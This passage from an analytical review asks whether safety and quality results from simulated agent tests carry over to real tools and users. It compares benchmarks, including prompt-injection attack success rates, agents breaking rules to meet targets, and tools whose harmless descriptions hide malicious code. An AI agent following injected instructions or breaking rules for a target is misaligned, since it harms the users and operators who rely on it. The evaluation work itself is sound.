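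Nubank then used Snowglobe to develop a successor that handled more kinds of card request. In simulation, the fifth version unnecessarily transferred customers to human staff in 16.0% of conversations, compared with 22.4% for the first. In a live trial, the successor raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 4.9 percentage points, and customer satisfaction rose sharply.

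The trial shows that the new agent was better than the card-delivery agent. It is a weak test of the simulator, because it did not compare the new agent with the earlier versions that the simulation had ranked lower. Some of those might have done just as well.

The same problem affects a second trial, in which the bank replaced GPT-5.2 with Qwen3.5-122B after screening 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. Self-service rose by 8.8 points and satisfaction did not change significantly. But in simulation, the Qwen model had failed to retrieve the right status information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. The team improved the Qwen model's prompt before the trial, so customers used a slightly different agent from the one tested in simulation.

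These results concern the quality of service. Alcobaça and colleagues state that the simulation does not test the bank's own systems, including delays, lasting changes and side effects. An agent that issues the wrong card would do its damage in those systems.

Studies that replace only the user help explain how an average can carry over when the details do not. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the user in retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. Simulated users made the agents look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones, and these errors partly cancel in the overall success rate. The agents' success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, and real users exposed different patterns of failure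 than simulated users did. The simulation represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English worst.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes two ways a simulated user can mislead. It may behave unlike a person, for instance by asking for clarification more or less often, or it may rate the finished conversation differently. Using human ratings would correct only the second problem.

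A simulated user can also change what a test measures without changing the score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that the agent is no longer solving the intended problem if the user leaks information, invents facts or stops early, even if the agent earns the same reward. One simulated telecom customer volunteered a name, saying "I'm John Smith, by the way." On the shared server, a simulated user who mentioned that the colleague had already approved the deletion would remove the risk the tester meant to study, and the agent would pass without showing whether it asks first.

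### Whether realistic environments reveal more harm

Li and colleagues claim that benchmarks in more realistic environments consistently report more unsafe behaviour. Their main example is OpenAgentSafety, which runs real software in containers and found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of safety-vulnerable tasks. They contrast this with a failure rate of 23.9% in ToolEmu's simulated environment.

The 23.9% is the failure rate of the safest agent that ToolEmu tested, while the other figure is a range. It would be fairer to compare 23.9% with the bottom of that range.

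The denominators also differ, because OpenAgentSafety's rates leave out runs in which the agent never reached the risky step. Across all runs, the judge rated about 30% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs and 41% of o3-mini's as unsafe. These were the safest and least safe models by this measure. If ToolEmu's 23.9% covers all of its test cases, the safest agents in the two benchmarks differ by about 6 points. OpenAgentSafety's judge also missed many unsafe runs, so the true difference could be larger, but scoring errors would explain that increase, rather than the realism of the tools.

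Scoring can easily produce a difference of this size. A later version of the *RAS-Eval* benchmark (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025) applied three scoring methods to the same 800 attacks on agents. The attack success rate was 70.1% with a language model as judge, 49.0% with an agent as judge, and 84.1% with checks on the tool calls and the state of the environment. This 35-point spread is wider than the gap between ToolEmu's 23.9% and the bottom of OpenAgentSafety's range.

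The benchmarks also use different tasks, and OpenAgentSafety's models are one to two years newer. Either difference could raise or lower the rate.

Other benchmarks in the survey do not fit the pattern. Agent-SafetyBench uses simulated tools, yet its agents behaved unsafely in 69.6% of cases on average. ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet a target, runs in containers. Violation rates for twelve models ranged from 12% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67% for Grok 4.20. A tester could support either conclusion by choosing which benchmarks to compare.

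The survey contains one comparison that uses the same models and the same general risk. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both test prompt injection. Attacks succeeded 40% to 100% of the time in AgentDojo, whose mock services keep state. In InjecAgent, which only presents a prepared tool output, attacks never succeeded against ten of the twelve models. This seems to support the claim, but the two benchmarks also use different tasks and attacks.

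The AgentDojo figures may be reversed and need checking before use. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have an attack success rate of 100%, whereas attacks on slightly older models from two of the same companies succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time in a public competition. Li and colleagues suggest that very capable agents follow every instruction, including an attacker's. But they calculated the rate as one minus a security score, and if that score already counted successful attacks, the results would be reversed. Grok 4.20 would then be the least safe model on AgentDojo instead of the safest, as it is on ODCV-Bench and AgentHarm.

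Li and colleagues' survey found almost no agreement across four benchmarks about which models are safest. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.10. The strongest correlation between any two benchmarks was −0.53, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, and it would be +0.53 if the AgentDojo scores were reversed. Even if the original figures are right, the four benchmarks test different risks, so their disagreement does not show that rankings fail to carry over from simulated tools to real ones.

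Realism could plausibly raise or lower the rate, since real software gives an agent more ways to do damage but also more ways to get stuck. To isolate its effect, an experiment has to hold everything else fixed. Yu and colleagues isolated the effect of a different factor, access to tools, in 1,500 scenarios at their simulated bank. Neither model they tested broke the rules when it could only write text, but with tools the violation rate reached 85% in some conditions. Because the bank was simulated throughout, the experiment does not show what would happen with real tools.

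### Why paired safety evidence is scarce

*RAS-Eval* contains 80 tasks and 3,802 attacks in its original version. Some of its tools can run in either a real or a simulated mode, which could allow a direct comparison. In the real mode, a tool contacts an outside service, with login tokens, delays and network errors. In the simulated mode, it reads and changes a data structure in memory. Fu and colleagues write that more security vulnerabilities occur in real execution, but they do not report results for the same attacks in both modes.

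The reported variety of failures is 32 with real tools and 16 with simulated ones. These figures appear to count possible combinations of failures, not observed ones. The benchmark defines six basic failures. One of them, making no tool call at all, can only occur alone. The other five can occur alone or together in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways, for a total of 32. Without the failure in which a tool breaks down while running, the total is 2⁴ − 1 + 1 = 16. The lower figure therefore follows from assuming that simulated tools never break down.

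The later version identifies a kind of failure that a purely text-based simulation would miss. In one type of attack, a tool has a harmless description but contains malicious code. The agent sees only the description, so the transcript may look innocent. The judge agent counted 10.0% of these attacks as successful, while the checks that included the environment's state counted 99.0%. A simulator that works only from the tool's description has no hidden code to run, so the harm would never occur and the results can't carry over to this risk, however accurate they are elsewhere.

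The same version uses real services for web searches and weather reports, but local stand-ins for bank transfers and hotel bookings. Most testers sensibly take a similar precaution. As a result, the tools that could do the most harm are the least likely to have results from a real service to compare with those from the stand-in.

Baek and colleagues came nearer to a paired design in the joint test by the Singapore and Korean institutes, where both sides used the same three agent models. One side used mocked or locally installed tools, and the other used live or locally installed ones. But the two sides built their environments independently. On one side the simulated user talked to the agent directly, while on the other the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. If one side found more leaks, the tools would be only one possible cause.

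| Evidence | Subject | What the comparison can test |
|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu's human validation | Safety | Whether flagged failures are plausible, but not missed failures |
| OpenAI's forecasts and later monitoring | Safety | Rates in real use, mostly for chats |
| Li and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks | Safety | No kind of transfer, because tasks, models and scoring all change |
| Fu and colleagues' two modes | Safety | Nothing yet, without paired results |
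| Baek and colleagues' joint test | Safety | The combined effect of different tools, users and designs |
| Bai and colleagues' live and cached tools | Task success | Average scores and the order of two models |
| Alcobaça and colleagues' bank agents | Service quality | Failure rates and the order of four versions |
| Seshadri and colleagues' real users | Task success | Success rates and kinds of failure |

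A tester could fill part of this gap with a disposable account on a real service. In the earlier example, the simulation flagged 50 of 200 tasks as unsafe. Running those 50 on the real service would show which 20 were false alarms. To find missed failures, the tester must also run some of the 150 tasks that looked safe.

If the tester picks 50 of the 150 tasks at random, the sample will contain about three of the ten missed failures on average, and multiplying the number found by three gives an estimate for the whole group. That estimate would be rough, because even if seven of the 150 tasks were unsafe with real tools, the sample would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them.
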